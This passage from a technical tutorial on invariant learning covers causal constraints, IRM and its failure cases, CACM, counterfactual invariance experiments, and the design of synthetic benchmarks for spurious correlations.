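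They prove that a predictor's average loss can stay the same across environments only if the predictor satisfies every independence that $X_{inv}$ satisfies. Any function of $X_{inv}$ alone inherits these independences, so a predictor that violates one of them must also use A. If $P(A \mid Y)$ then changes while $P(Y \mid X_{inv})$ stays the same, the link between the predictor's output and the label changes, and for some such change the average loss changes too. They therefore conclude that a method that always imposes the same constraint must fail on some dataset.

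The cow program shows how the wrong constraint can make a model use the landscape it was meant to ignore. If a method requires predictions to be independent of landscape without conditioning on the label, the model has to predict "cow" equally often on grass and on sand. A rule based on shape alone cannot do that unless it ignores the shape, because in the first country cow shapes make up 65% of the grass pictures and 35% of the sand pictures. The best predictor that meets the requirement has to use the landscape to cancel this imbalance, and it is right 62% of the time in the first country, compared with 75% for the shape rule.

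The last step of the theorem assumes that a predictor which satisfies the wrong constraint must violate the right one, but a predictor that gives the same answer for every picture satisfies both. Its loss is also the same in every environment, provided the label frequencies are the same. The theorem is best read as a statement about useful predictors, namely that the wrong constraint rules out the one based on $X_{inv}$.

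Which independences follow also depends on the arrow $X_{inv} \rightarrow Y$. Kaur and colleagues also work out the anticausal version, in which the confounded path becomes $X_{inv} \leftarrow Y \leftarrow C \rightarrow A$. The label is no longer a collider on this path, so conditioning on it closes the path. Independence given the label then holds for all four relations, and a method that always imposes it is safe on anticausal datasets, provided it also conditions on E when E and $X_{inv}$ are correlated. To show where a method that conditions on the label fails, a designer needs a confounded dataset in which the invariant component causes the label.

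### What the constraints leave open

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a stricter demand. Testers of language models often edit a detail that should not matter, such as the cuisine in a restaurant review, and check whether the prediction changes. Write $X(a)$ for the input we would have seen had the attribute been set to $a$ and all else left alone. A predictor f is **counterfactually invariant** to A if

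$$f(X(a)) = f(X(a')) \quad \text{for all values } a, a'.$$

No dataset contains both versions of the same input, so Veitch and colleagues derive consequences that can be tested on ordinary data. These agree with the table above. If the label causes the text, a counterfactually invariant predictor is independent of A given Y. If the text causes the label and the link with A comes from confounding, the predictor is independent of A without conditioning. If the text causes the label but the link comes from selection, the predictor is independent of A given Y, provided that the attribute's influence on the text carries no information of its own about the label. In fairness research, the unconditional independence is called demographic parity and the conditional one equalized odds. The causal graph determines which of them a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies.

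These independences are necessary but not sufficient, as the coin example shows. $X_{inv}$ and C are fair coins, $A=C$, and Y is 1 if either coin is 1. Suppose one predictor outputs $X_{inv}$ and a second outputs 1 when $X_{inv}$ and A differ. Each is right on three of the four equally likely combinations and is independent of A, as the constraint for a confounded attribute requires, so neither the training loss nor the penalty can distinguish them. But changing A reverses every prediction of the second predictor. If the test environment sets $A = 1-C$, its accuracy falls from 75% to 25%, while the first predictor's stays at 75%.

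*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) claims a sufficient set of conditions for a different graph, the causal one, $X_{inv} \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X_{sp}$. The method learns two sets of features, Φ for the invariant part and Ψ for the rest. Φ and Ψ must be independent given the label within each environment, and together they must keep all the information that the input holds about the label. The distribution of the label given Φ must also be the same in every training environment. Keeping all the information matters because a model that discards part of $X_{inv}$ can look stable in training and fail when the discarded part shifts. However, the stated conditions still allow a useless solution. When label frequencies are the same in every environment, as in the cow program, Φ can be constant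 and Ψ can hold the whole picture. The training objective discourages this solution by also training Φ to predict the label accurately.

Even a truly invariant predictor can fail in a new environment. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor in training is also the best one in testing, if label frequencies and the causal relations stay the same and only the confounding or selection changes. For confounded attributes they have to assume in addition that $X_{inv}$ and the confounder contribute to the label additively:

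$$Y = g(X_{inv}) + \tilde g(C) + \text{noise}.$$

The result fails when $X_{inv}$ and C interact in determining Y. For example, let $X_{inv}$ be a fair coin and let Y be 1 when exactly one of $X_{inv}$ and C is 1. If C is 1 in 20% of the training rows and 80% of the test rows, $P(Y=1 \mid X_{inv}=1)$ falls from 0.8 to 0.2, although both labels remain equally common. No method could learn the test relation between $X_{inv}$ and Y from such training data.

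Invariance can also reduce accuracy by excluding information that would still be predictive in other environments. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A helpfulness predictor that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore the extra detail because sentiment influenced it, even if detail helps readers in every environment.

### Tests on images

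Kaur and colleagues turned the table into a training method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM). The user supplies the graph, or just the relation of each attribute to the label. The method finds the valid constraints by d-separation and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for each attribute. For a causal attribute the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{e} \sum_{y} \sum_{a<a'} \text{MMD}\big(P(\phi \mid a, y, e),\; P(\phi \mid a', y, e)\big),$$

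where φ is the model's output scores, λ sets the strength, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures the distance between two distributions. The penalty is zero when, within each environment and label, the scores have the same distribution for every value of the attribute.

The tests used two datasets in which two attributes shift at once. The first combines Colored MNIST, in which colour is a causal attribute, with rotation, an independent attribute. Colour agrees with the binary label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. The digits are rotated by 15° and 60° in training and 90° in testing. The second dataset uses small NORB, which contains photographs of toys in five categories. Lighting is correlated with category in training (0.9 and 0.95) but not in testing, and azimuth, the horizontal viewing angle, varies independently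 of category. The comparison included ERM and fourteen other methods, including IRM. Accuracies on the test environment are in percent.

| Shifting attributes | ERM | Best of the other fourteen | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: colour | 30.9 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| Digits: rotation | 61.9 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Digits: colour and rotation | 25.2 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Toys: lighting | 65.5 | 66.7 | 85.4 |
| Toys: azimuth | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
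| Toys: lighting and azimuth | 64.0 | 64.2 | 69.6 |

CACM has no real advantage on the independent attributes. The theory predicts this for rotation, because three of the other methods impose the same constraint there. Its gains come from the causal attributes. With 25% label noise, the highest achievable accuracy on the digits is 75%, so 70.4% on colour alone is close to the limit. On the combined task, 54.1% is only slightly better than guessing because the label is binary, and a method can rank second with chance-level accuracy.

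On both datasets, CACM also received the colour or lighting of every training example, which its competitors did not. Kaur and colleagues tested how much this mattered on a synthetic dataset with a causal attribute, where every method saw the attribute as one of two input numbers. CACM reached 89.3% and the best competitor 79.9%. When they also split the data into environments by the value of the attribute, the best competitor reached 75.0%. On Waterbirds, a set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, every method had the background labels, and CACM's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 84.5%, against 78.5% for the next best. The extra labels evidently do not explain all of CACM's advantage.

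The cleanest evidence for the theory compares constraints within one method. For lighting on small NORB, where the other settings were the same, the results were:

| Constraint on $X_{inv}$ and lighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Independent | 72.7% |
| Independent given E | 76.2% |
| Independent given Y | 79.7% |
| Independent given Y and E | 85.4% |

Lighting is a causal attribute, so the last two constraints are both valid when the graph has no link between E and $X_{inv}$. They performed similarly on the digits, at 69.7% and 70.4%. On small NORB, the environments contain different toys, which links E to $X_{inv}$, so only the last constraint is valid. The gain of nearly six points occurred on this dataset, as the graph predicts.

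All three invalid constraints still beat ERM's 65.5%, but tuning may have hidden the harm they do. Kaur and colleagues chose λ and the other settings using validation data from the test distribution, and such a search can weaken a harmful penalty until it does little damage. When they raised λ from 1 to 100, accuracy fell below 40% under the constraint that conditions only on E, but barely changed under the valid constraint. A wrong graph could therefore do much more harm than the table suggests when there is no test data to tune on.

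These 2022 experiments used networks no larger than a ResNet-50 and covered only causal and independent attributes. For the other two relations, Kaur and colleagues relied on small synthetic datasets with two input numbers. The unconditional constraint did better on the confounded dataset and the label-conditioned one did better on the causal and selected datasets, as the theorem requires. But the confounded dataset is flawed because the hidden cause often raises the label by one in training and never changes it in testing. By the equations, the label matches the value set by $X_{inv}$ in 77.5% of training cases and all test cases. The environment therefore changes how the label is generated as well as changing the attribute, which the theory excludes. The unconditional constraint's better result on this dataset therefore cannot be attributed to the attribute's shift alone.

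### Tests on text

Veitch and colleagues ran the corresponding comparison on text by training BERT, a 2018 language model, with either the unconditional or the label-conditioned penalty. In a first experiment, they planted an attribute in clothing reviews by drawing a random bit and altering common words such as "the" when the bit was 1. The task was to predict the review's score, which is an anticausal problem because people write a review to explain their score. Veitch and colleagues controlled the bit, so they could produce the counterfactual version of every review and count how often the prediction changed. It changed for 1.4% of reviews with the label-conditioned penalty, the valid one here, and for at least 2.8% with the unconditional penalty. Strong versions of the unconditional penalty also badly damaged accuracy.

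A second experiment used sentiment as the attribute. Predicting whether readers found a review helpful is causal, because they vote after reading the text, while predicting whether the product is tagged "clothing" is anticausal. On both tasks, the valid penalty made predictions less sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. On the anticausal task, the unconditional penalty made predictions more sensitive than they were with no penalty, much as the wrong constraint in the cow example forces the model to use the landscape.

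Veitch and colleagues trained the models on data in which sentiment and label agreed 30% of the time, then varied that rate in the test data. On the causal task, a model without a penalty did worse than chance once the rate reached 80%. Models with the valid penalty lost less accuracy as the rate changed, but were somewhat less accurate on the training distribution. The confounding on that task was artificial. The researchers set the number of votes that counts as "helpful" separately for positive and negative reviews, which makes the label depend directly on sentiment. The label is still a collider between the text and sentiment, so the independences are the same as with a hidden common cause. However, the test does not show that the method works with confounding as it occurs in collected reviews.

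They tested a link that nobody planted, using the sentence pairs in which negation words tend to appear with contradictions. The label-conditioned penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, with little loss in overall accuracy, while the unconditional penalty did not improve it. When they made the penalty too strong, the model gave the same answer for every pair, so its accuracy on the worst combination fell to zero.

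## Writing the equations: a worked example

A causal graph leaves the size of every effect open, and in the cow program a change to two probabilities was enough to turn a failure of ERM into a pass. The regression problem that Arjovsky and colleagues use to motivate IRM, already mentioned in connection with selection diagrams, is small enough to solve by hand, so it is a good place to see what each number in the equations does. Write N(m, v) for a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The equations are

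$$X_{inv} \leftarrow N(0, s^2),\qquad Y \leftarrow X_{inv} + N(0, s^2),\qquad X_{sp} \leftarrow Y + N(0, 1).$$

The environment E sets $s^2$, the variance of both $X_{inv}$ and the label's noise. The label is now a number, and the learner predicts it by least squares.

### The coefficients in each environment

With a single feature of mean zero, the least-squares coefficient is the feature's covariance with the label divided by the feature's variance. For $X_{inv}$ that is $s^2/s^2 = 1$. The variance of $Y$ is $2s^2$, and $X_{sp}$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, so the coefficient on $X_{sp}$ is $2s^2/(2s^2+1)$.

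For both features together, start from $X_{inv}$. Once we know it, Y has mean $X_{inv}$ and variance $s^2$. $X_{sp}$ is then a second reading of Y, with an error of variance 1. The best estimate weights each source by the inverse of its variance, $1/s^2$ and 1, and dividing by their sum gives

$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{1+s^2}\,X_{inv} + \frac{s^2}{1+s^2}\,X_{sp}.$$

| Features in the regression | Coefficient | $s^2 = 0.1$ | $s^2 = 2$ |
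|---|---|---|---|
| $X_{inv}$ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_{sp}$ alone | $2s^2/(2s^2+1)$ | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Both: on $X_{inv}$ | $1/(1+s^2)$ | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Both: on $X_{sp}$ | $s^2/(1+s^2)$ | 0.09 | 0.67 |

Only the first row is the same in both environments. A learner trained on both features in the environment where $s^2=2$ puts two thirds of its weight on $X_{sp}$, which is the right choice in that environment.

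### One fit, four tests

Take the model fitted on both features at $s^2=2$, with weights 1/3 and 2/3, and compare it with the invariant predictor $\hat Y = X_{inv}$. For any weights a on $X_{inv}$ and b on $X_{sp}$, the mean squared error is

$$R = s^2\big[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\big] + b^2,$$

which comes to $s^2/9 + 4/9$ for the fitted model and $s^2$ for the invariant predictor. The last test in the table keeps $s^2=2$ and reverses the equation for $X_{sp}$.

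| Test environment | Fit on both features | Invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| $s^2 = 0.1$ | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| $s^2 = 2$, as in training | 0.67 | 2 |
| $s^2 = 10$ | 1.56 | 10 |
| $s^2 = 2$ and $X_{sp} \leftarrow -Y + N(0,1)$ | 9.56 | 2 |

A tester who chose $s^2=10$ would conclude that using the spurious feature is better by a factor of six, while one who chose the first or last row would conclude the opposite. If the tests change only the noise, the fitted model has the lower error whenever $s^2$ is above 0.5. Its worst-case error is also lower, at most 1.56 for values of $s^2$ up to 10, compared with 10 for the invariant predictor.

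This seems to conflict with the claim by Arjovsky and colleagues that only the invariant predictor has finite worst-case error, but their claim covers a much larger set of environments. They allow any intervention that keeps the graph free of loops, preserves the mean of Y given its direct causes, and keeps the variance of the label's noise within a finite range. For example, they allow replacing the equation for $X_{sp}$ with the constant one million, which raises the fitted model's squared error above 400 billion. The case for the invariant predictor therefore depends on interventions on $X_{sp}$. Changing the noise is a different test from reversing a mechanism, and a dataset with only noise changes does not reward a learner for dropping the spurious feature.

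### What stays the same between environments

Because E also changes the label's noise, Y is not independent of E given $X_{inv}$. Only Y's conditional mean is stable, and several methods require more than a stable conditional mean.

One is invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) developed in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* to find the direct causes of a variable. For every subset of the features, the method tests whether a single set of coefficients leaves prediction errors that are independent of the features in the subset and have the same distribution in every environment. It then reports the features that all the accepted subsets share. If some subset really meets the tested condition, the method has a controlled, low probability of reporting a feature outside it.

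The worked example breaks the assumption. The errors have variance $2s^2$ with no features and $s^2$ with $X_{inv}$ alone. With $X_{sp}$ alone or with both features, the coefficients change between environments. Given enough data, the method rejects all four subsets, including the correct one. If the designer fixes the label's noise at variance 1 and lets E change only the variance of $X_{inv}$, the subset $\{X_{inv}\}$ passes. The subset with both features also passes, because this is covariate shift and the whole conditional distribution of Y given the features is stable. The method reports $X_{inv}$ because it is the only feature in both accepted subsets.

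Another family of methods, which includes risk extrapolation (REx), looks for a predictor with the same average loss in every environment. This approach fails in the worked example. The formula for R is constant in $s^2$ only if the square bracket is zero, which requires $b=1$ and $a=0$. The only linear predictor with equal loss in every environment is therefore $\hat Y = X_{sp}$, which relies entirely on the spurious feature and has error 1 at every noise level.

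Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, show that the problem can arise even when $P(Y \mid X_{inv})$ is the same everywhere. If the label is harder to predict at some values of $X_{inv}$ than at others, and the environment changes how common those values are, the invariant predictor's average loss differs between environments. Methods that equalize losses can then fail even with unlimited data. IRM is still correct with unlimited data, but it needs more data to reach the correct answer. They reweight the examples so that any two environments count each value of $X_{inv}$ equally before comparing losses. A dataset designer can more simply keep the label's noise constant, unless the test is about noise.

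### The IRM objective

IRM demands only a stable conditional mean, so the worked example suits it. The method splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a final predictor w on top of it:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment e. In words, the same w must be the best possible one in each environment separately.

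Minimizing the worst training error does not achieve this because, as Arjovsky and colleagues prove, under mild conditions it is equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of the training errors. In the worked example, every variance and covariance is linear in $s^2$, so a weighted average of environments has the same solution as one environment with an intermediate $s^2$. Arjovsky and colleagues train with $s^2$ equal to 10 and 20. Weighting these environments equally gives the solution for $s^2 = 15$, which puts 15/16 of the model's weight on $X_{sp}$. Forcing the features to have the same distribution in every environment also fails, because the variance of $X_{inv}$ differs between environments.

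The constraint in IRM contains an optimization problem of its own for each environment, so in practice researchers use a version called IRMv1. It fixes w at the number 1, lets Φ be the whole predictor, and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_{w}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\Big\|^2.$$

The gradient is zero when scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss. A more obvious penalty would be the distance between w and the best w in each environment, but that distance is discontinuous at the solution we want, because least squares enlarges the weight on $X_{sp}$ to compensate as the representation shrinks $X_{sp}$ towards zero.

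For a linear predictor $aX_{inv} + bX_{sp}$ and squared error, the penalty is zero in an environment if

$$s^2\big[(a+b)^2 + b^2 - a - 2b\big] + b^2 = 0.$$

In a single environment, the solutions to this equation form an ellipse that includes the ordinary fit on both features. If two environments have different values of $s^2$, the equation holds in both only when the bracket and $b^2$ are both zero, so $b=0$ and $a$ is either 0 or 1. The only remaining solutions are the predictor that always outputs zero and the invariant predictor. Minimizing the first term of the objective selects the invariant predictor because its loss is lower.

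### Noise, shift strength and mixing

How much ERM relies on the spurious feature depends on the variance of the label's noise, $\sigma_Y^2$, and the variance of the noise in $X_{sp}$, $\sigma_{sp}^2$. The fit on both features gives $X_{sp}$ the weight $\sigma_Y^2/(\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_{sp}^2)$ and $X_{inv}$ the rest. The weight on $X_{sp}$ therefore rises with label noise and falls with noise in $X_{sp}$, and the variance of $X_{inv}$ does not affect it. A designer can set this weight to any level between 0 and 1 before deciding anything about the test.

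The strength of the shift is a separate choice. Let the test equation be $X_{sp} \leftarrow cY + N(0,1)$, with $c=1$ in training, and keep $s^2=2$. The ERM model, fitted on both features, has an error of 1.56 at $c=0.5$, 3.33 at $c=0$ and 9.56 at $c=-1$, while the invariant predictor's error stays at 2. As $c$ falls from 1, ERM's error overtakes the invariant predictor's at about $c=0.35$. ERM is still more accurate when the link between feature and label is half as strong as in training, so someone who tested only at $c=0.5$ would conclude that the spurious feature does no harm.

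In the small example, each component is one visible column, which makes the problem easier than any image problem. Arjovsky and colleagues extend the example by giving each component ten dimensions. Some versions also add a hidden ten-dimensional variable that influences both components and the label. In some versions, the learner receives $X = S(X_{inv}, X_{sp})$, where S is a fixed orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that mixes the coordinates.

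In two dimensions, mixing the components with a 45° rotation produces the columns $U = (X_{inv}+X_{sp})/\sqrt2$ and $V = (X_{inv}-X_{sp})/\sqrt2$. The invariant predictor still exists, since $X_{inv} = (U+V)/\sqrt2$, but it needs both columns, so a method that only selects columns can no longer isolate it. Ordinary regression still can, because its coefficients can undo the rotation. Its fitted predictions don't change, and the designer can rotate the learned coefficients back to see how much weight each component received. Unlike other invertible matrices, an orthogonal matrix also preserves lengths, so it doesn't make one component larger and easier to learn.

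The experiment used 1000 samples from each of three training environments, in which a parameter e took the values 0.2, 2 and 5. In half of the eight versions the label's noise had variance $e^2$, and in the other half the noise in $X_{sp}$ did. (The paper calls the first kind "homoskedastic", which normally means constant noise, so the equations are the safer guide for rebuilding the data.) IRM recovered the most accurate weights in all eight versions, mostly with errors orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject most features as causes, and so missed true ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this method because its basic form doesn't allow for changes in the label's noise or for a hidden variable, and each appears in half of the versions.

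### How many environments

Three environments are far fewer than the theory requires for ten spurious dimensions. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear IRM that needs about $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the representation. For 20 input dimensions and rank 10, that is 12 environments, though Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic.

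Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, find a sharper threshold for classification. In their model the label y is 1 or −1, the invariant features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c$, and the $d_e$ spurious features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$, where the vector $\mu_e$ differs between environments. The learner has unlimited data, and its input is a linear mixture of all the features. If E now denotes the number of training environments, the invariant predictor is the optimum of the IRM objective if and only if $E > d_e$, apart from degenerate cases.

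A case with two spurious features shows why. Both have variance 1, and their mean vector is (2y, y) in the first environment and (y, 2y) in the second. Each feature's relationship to the label changes between environments. But their sum, divided by $\sqrt2$ to keep its variance at 1, has mean 2.12y in both, so the same classifier on it is optimal in both and meets IRM's invariance condition. If there is also one invariant feature with mean y and variance 1, a classifier on that feature has a 16% error rate, compared with only 1.7% for the spurious sum. The spurious solution therefore has lower training loss, so training favours it. In a test environment with mean (−2y, −y), it is wrong on 98% of examples. A third training environment with mean (2y, −y) would have shown that the sum is not invariant, since no weighted sum of the two features has the same nonzero mean in all three.

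Two later papers reach the same count in different ways. Wong and colleagues' guarantee for linear regression requires more environments than spurious dimensions. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a sufficient condition with the same requirement, and adds that fewer environments can be enough when the spurious variation has more structure.

The ten-dimensional experiment had this structure. Suppose $s^2$ scales both $X_{inv}$ and the label's noise, and every spurious coordinate keeps its own noise of variance 1. The condition for a zero penalty then has the same form as before, with a multiple of $s^2$ added to the sum of the squared weights on the spurious coordinates. Two environments force that sum to zero, whether there are ten coordinates or ten thousand. Rosenfeld and colleagues give every environment its own mean vector, so each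 new environment rules out only one more direction. The required number of environments depends on how they differ as much as on the number of dimensions. If a designer varies only one parameter across environments, IRM's problem is much easier than the number of dimensions suggests.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* proves a general result for IRM with an unrestricted final predictor w, which is not the version people run. If inputs and labels take finitely many values, and their probabilities are analytic (very smooth) functions of the environment's parameters, then almost any two environments are enough to determine which representations are invariant across all environments.

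Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear predictors is more discouraging. They construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training environments and behaves like ERM everywhere else. Almost all the training data fall in the first region, so the predictor's IRMv1 penalty is tiny, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious dimensions grows. In a test environment far enough from the training ones, nearly every example falls in the second region, and if the spurious correlations are reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong almost every time. This proves that the objective doesn't rule out such a predictor, but the theorem doesn't address whether training a network would produce one.

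### When IRMv1 accepts the wrong predictor

In the Gaussian example, the penalty left only two solutions, the right one and a useless one, but it can do worse on a problem that looks just as simple. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* studies a problem with a label of 1 or −1 and two inputs that are noisy copies of the label. The first copy is flipped 10% of the time in every environment. The second is flipped with probability β, which is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.25 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment. The loss is half the squared error, and "linear IRM" is the limit of IRMv1 as λ goes to infinity.

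| β | ERM | Full IRM | Linear IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM depends on the unstable input even more than ERM does. Its predictor outputs about 0.96 when both inputs are 1 and 0.29 when only the first is, with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. The penalty is zero when rescaling all the outputs by the same factor would not reduce the loss, which is true of this predictor at every value of β. Adding environments therefore cannot raise its penalty, and linear IRM still chooses it however many environments with β below 0.28 are added. The full constraint requires the mean label at each output value to be the same in every environment. Where this predictor outputs 0.96, the mean label is 0.95 at β = 0.2 and 0 at β = 0.9, so full IRM rejects it.

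All three predictors in the table have the same sign as the first input, so each classifies 90% of the examples correctly in every environment. A tester who recorded only accuracy would see no difference between them.

The example's outcome also depends on which input is stronger. When the stable input is flipped 25% of the time and β is set to 0.1 and 0.2, linear IRM finds the invariant predictor. The method became known for its results in this setting, so the level of label noise determined whether the researchers saw it succeed.

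Finite samples also rarely satisfy invariance exactly. With a 25% flip rate on the stable input and β equal to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, linear IRM succeeds on the true distributions. In the paper's example, after each rate moved by half a percentage point or less, as it would in a finite sample, the only predictor that satisfied the constraint was the one that always outputs zero. A moderate λ tolerates such errors, but there is no accepted principle for choosing it.

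### Whether the invariant component says everything about the label

In the worked example, $X_{sp}$ contains information about Y that $X_{inv}$ lacks, because the program computes $X_{sp}$ from Y after adding the label's noise. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls $X_{inv}$ *partially informative* in this case, and *fully informative* if Y is independent of the whole input given $X_{inv}$. The designer can make $X_{inv}$ fully informative by changing only the last equation, to $X_{sp} \leftarrow X_{inv} + N(0,1)$. The coefficients on $X_{inv}$ and $X_{sp}$ are then 1 and 0 in every environment, and ERM alone finds the invariant predictor.

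Classification is harder because a model can use the spurious feature without making any training errors. Ahuja and colleagues let $X_{inv}$ be a fair coin with values 0 and 1, set Y equal to it, and let $X_{sp}$ agree with it more than half the time. A linear classifier with weight 1 on $X_{inv}$, weight 0.5 on $X_{sp}$, and a threshold of 0.75 classifies all four combinations correctly, so neither training error nor the IRM constraint (with error rate as the loss) rules it out. It also stays correct if the two features agree more or less often. But if a test environment contains the new value $X_{sp}=10$, the classifier outputs 1 whatever $X_{inv}$ is. Even infinitely many training environments of the same kind would not rule out this classifier.

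The missing condition is overlap between the training and test supports, the sets of values that can occur under each distribution. Ahuja and colleagues' result for linear regression requires no overlap, since a line fitted in one region remains correct in another. For linear classification, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee success if the supports of the invariant features differ. When $X_{inv}$ is fully informative, the supports of the spurious features must match as well. Even then, invariance alone is not enough, and their guarantee also requires an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation keeps and so discourages unneeded features.

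They also argue that most datasets with human annotators are fully informative, because the annotator looks at the object and ignores the background. They give blurred pictures as an exception, since a person might use the background to guess. If that is right, the cow program and the worked example represent the rarer case. Designs like these are popular because ERM fails on them and IRM often succeeds, which is a reason to include a fully informative design as well.

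Even with a fully informative design, a regularized regression can use $X_{sp}$. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study labels that depend only on the invariant feature. Plain least squares learns no spurious correlation on average, but ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss, does. For example, suppose the two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the true weights are 1 on the invariant feature and 0 on the spurious one. With unlimited data and λ = 0.1, ridge regression returns weights of 0.73 and 0.23, because spreading the weight over two similar features makes the sum of squares smaller. At correlation 0.5, the spurious weight is only 0.05. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the λ with the lowest error on the training distribution lies in a range where the spurious correlation is still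 growing with λ. Someone who tunes λ on held-out data from the training environments, as most people do, will therefore choose a model that relies somewhat on $X_{sp}$.

### Whether a learner can find the invariant component

Even when the environments determine the invariant component, finding it may take too many samples or too much computation. Zhou and colleagues analyse inputs with d dimensions, of which k are invariant. They measure the diversity of the environments by γ, roughly the largest difference between environments in the mean of a spurious coordinate given $X_{inv}$. In a model where the environment changes how strongly the label drives each spurious coordinate, reliable recovery starts at a number of samples per environment proportional to

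$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of environments. Multiplying by $|\mathcal E|$ gives the total sample size, and the number of environments cancels. Doubling it saves nothing overall, while doubling γ cuts the total to a quarter. A designer with a fixed budget should therefore move the training environments further apart before adding more of them.

The formula requires the differences between environments to cover every spurious direction, which takes at least $d-k+1$ environments. γ also does not suit every design. In the worked example, the mean of $X_{sp}$ given $X_{inv}$ is $X_{inv}$ in every environment, so γ is zero, yet two environments are enough for IRM. This does not contradict the theorem, whose model excludes changes in the label's noise, but a low γ does not prove that a dataset is unusable.

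Their synthetic tests used 20 dimensions, four of them invariant, and four environments, and measured the share of invariant coordinates that a method identified. Increasing γ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised this share from 20%, the expected result of picking four coordinates at random, to 100%. Increasing the sample size from 200 to 2000 raised it from 70% to 100%, and a tenfold increase in the signal-to-noise ratio raised it from 75% to 93%. The first gain is the largest, but it also starts from the lowest baseline, so the gains are not a fair ranking of the three factors. The theorem's condition requires 17 environments rather than four, so these tests illustrate the trend but don't check the formula.

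The other half of the paper concerns computation. Zhou and colleagues construct datasets with a single invariant direction and as few as two environments, on which exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate number of samples. Any fast algorithm that did the same would solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume to be hard. The result is conditional on this assumption. Known hardness results for similar problems motivate it, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it follows directly from them. In their experiments, exhaustive search reached the same accuracy as the best fast method with up to 27 times fewer samples.

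With 20 columns, four of them invariant, there are only 4,845 four-column subsets to try, so the designer of a small, unmixed dataset can run the exhaustive search too. If the search finds the invariant columns and the method under test does not, the data were sufficient and the method is at fault. If the search also fails, the usual causes are too few samples or environments that are too similar, and a poor score on that dataset is weak evidence about the method.

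## Test problems, reference predictors and scoring

Besides writing the equations, the designer has to decide how to sample the test data, which reference scores to report and how to choose each method's settings. Any of these decisions can change which method looks best. Aubin and colleagues addressed them in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, which presents six small problems. The name comes from software engineering, where a unit test checks one part of a program.

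### Three problems and their rotated versions

In the standard setting, every problem has five invariant and five spurious columns, and the correct predictor is a linear rule on the invariant ones.

The **causes-and-effects** problem extends the worked regression example to vectors:

$$X_{inv} \leftarrow N(0,s^2),\quad Z \leftarrow W_1X_{inv}+N(0,s^2),\quad X_{sp} \leftarrow W_2Z+N(0,1),\quad Y \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Z_j.$$

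The label is the average of the five entries of Z, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are random matrices. As before, $s^2$ depends on the environment, and its values here are 0.1, 1.5 and 2.

In the **cows-and-camels** problem, the fork version of the cow problem, ERM fails only because the animal columns are scaled by 0.01 and so need large weights, which take a long time to learn. Before scaling, these columns have mean 1 for cows and −1 for camels. In the three environments, the landscape matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of examples, and cows make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the animals.

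The **small-margin** problem is anticausal, with the graph $X_{inv} \leftarrow Y \rightarrow X_{sp} \leftarrow E$. The two labels are equally likely. In every environment, each invariant column has mean 0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other. The spurious columns have mean vector $\mu^e$ for one label and $-\mu^e$ for the other, with $\mu^e$ drawn separately for each environment from a standard Gaussian. The two classes are typically about ten times as far apart in the spurious columns as in the invariant ones. Within one environment, the spurious columns therefore separate the classes almost perfectly, and a method has to accept some training errors to find the stable rule.

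Each problem also has a rotated version, in which one random rotation mixes all ten columns in the same way in every environment.

### The shuffled test split and the oracle

Training and validation data come directly from the equations. For the test data, Aubin and colleagues sample from the same equations and then shuffle the spurious columns across the examples within each environment. Each example keeps its own label and invariant columns but receives another example's spurious columns, so $X_{sp}$ keeps its overall distribution but loses its connection to the label. In the rotated problems, the shuffling has to happen before the rotation.

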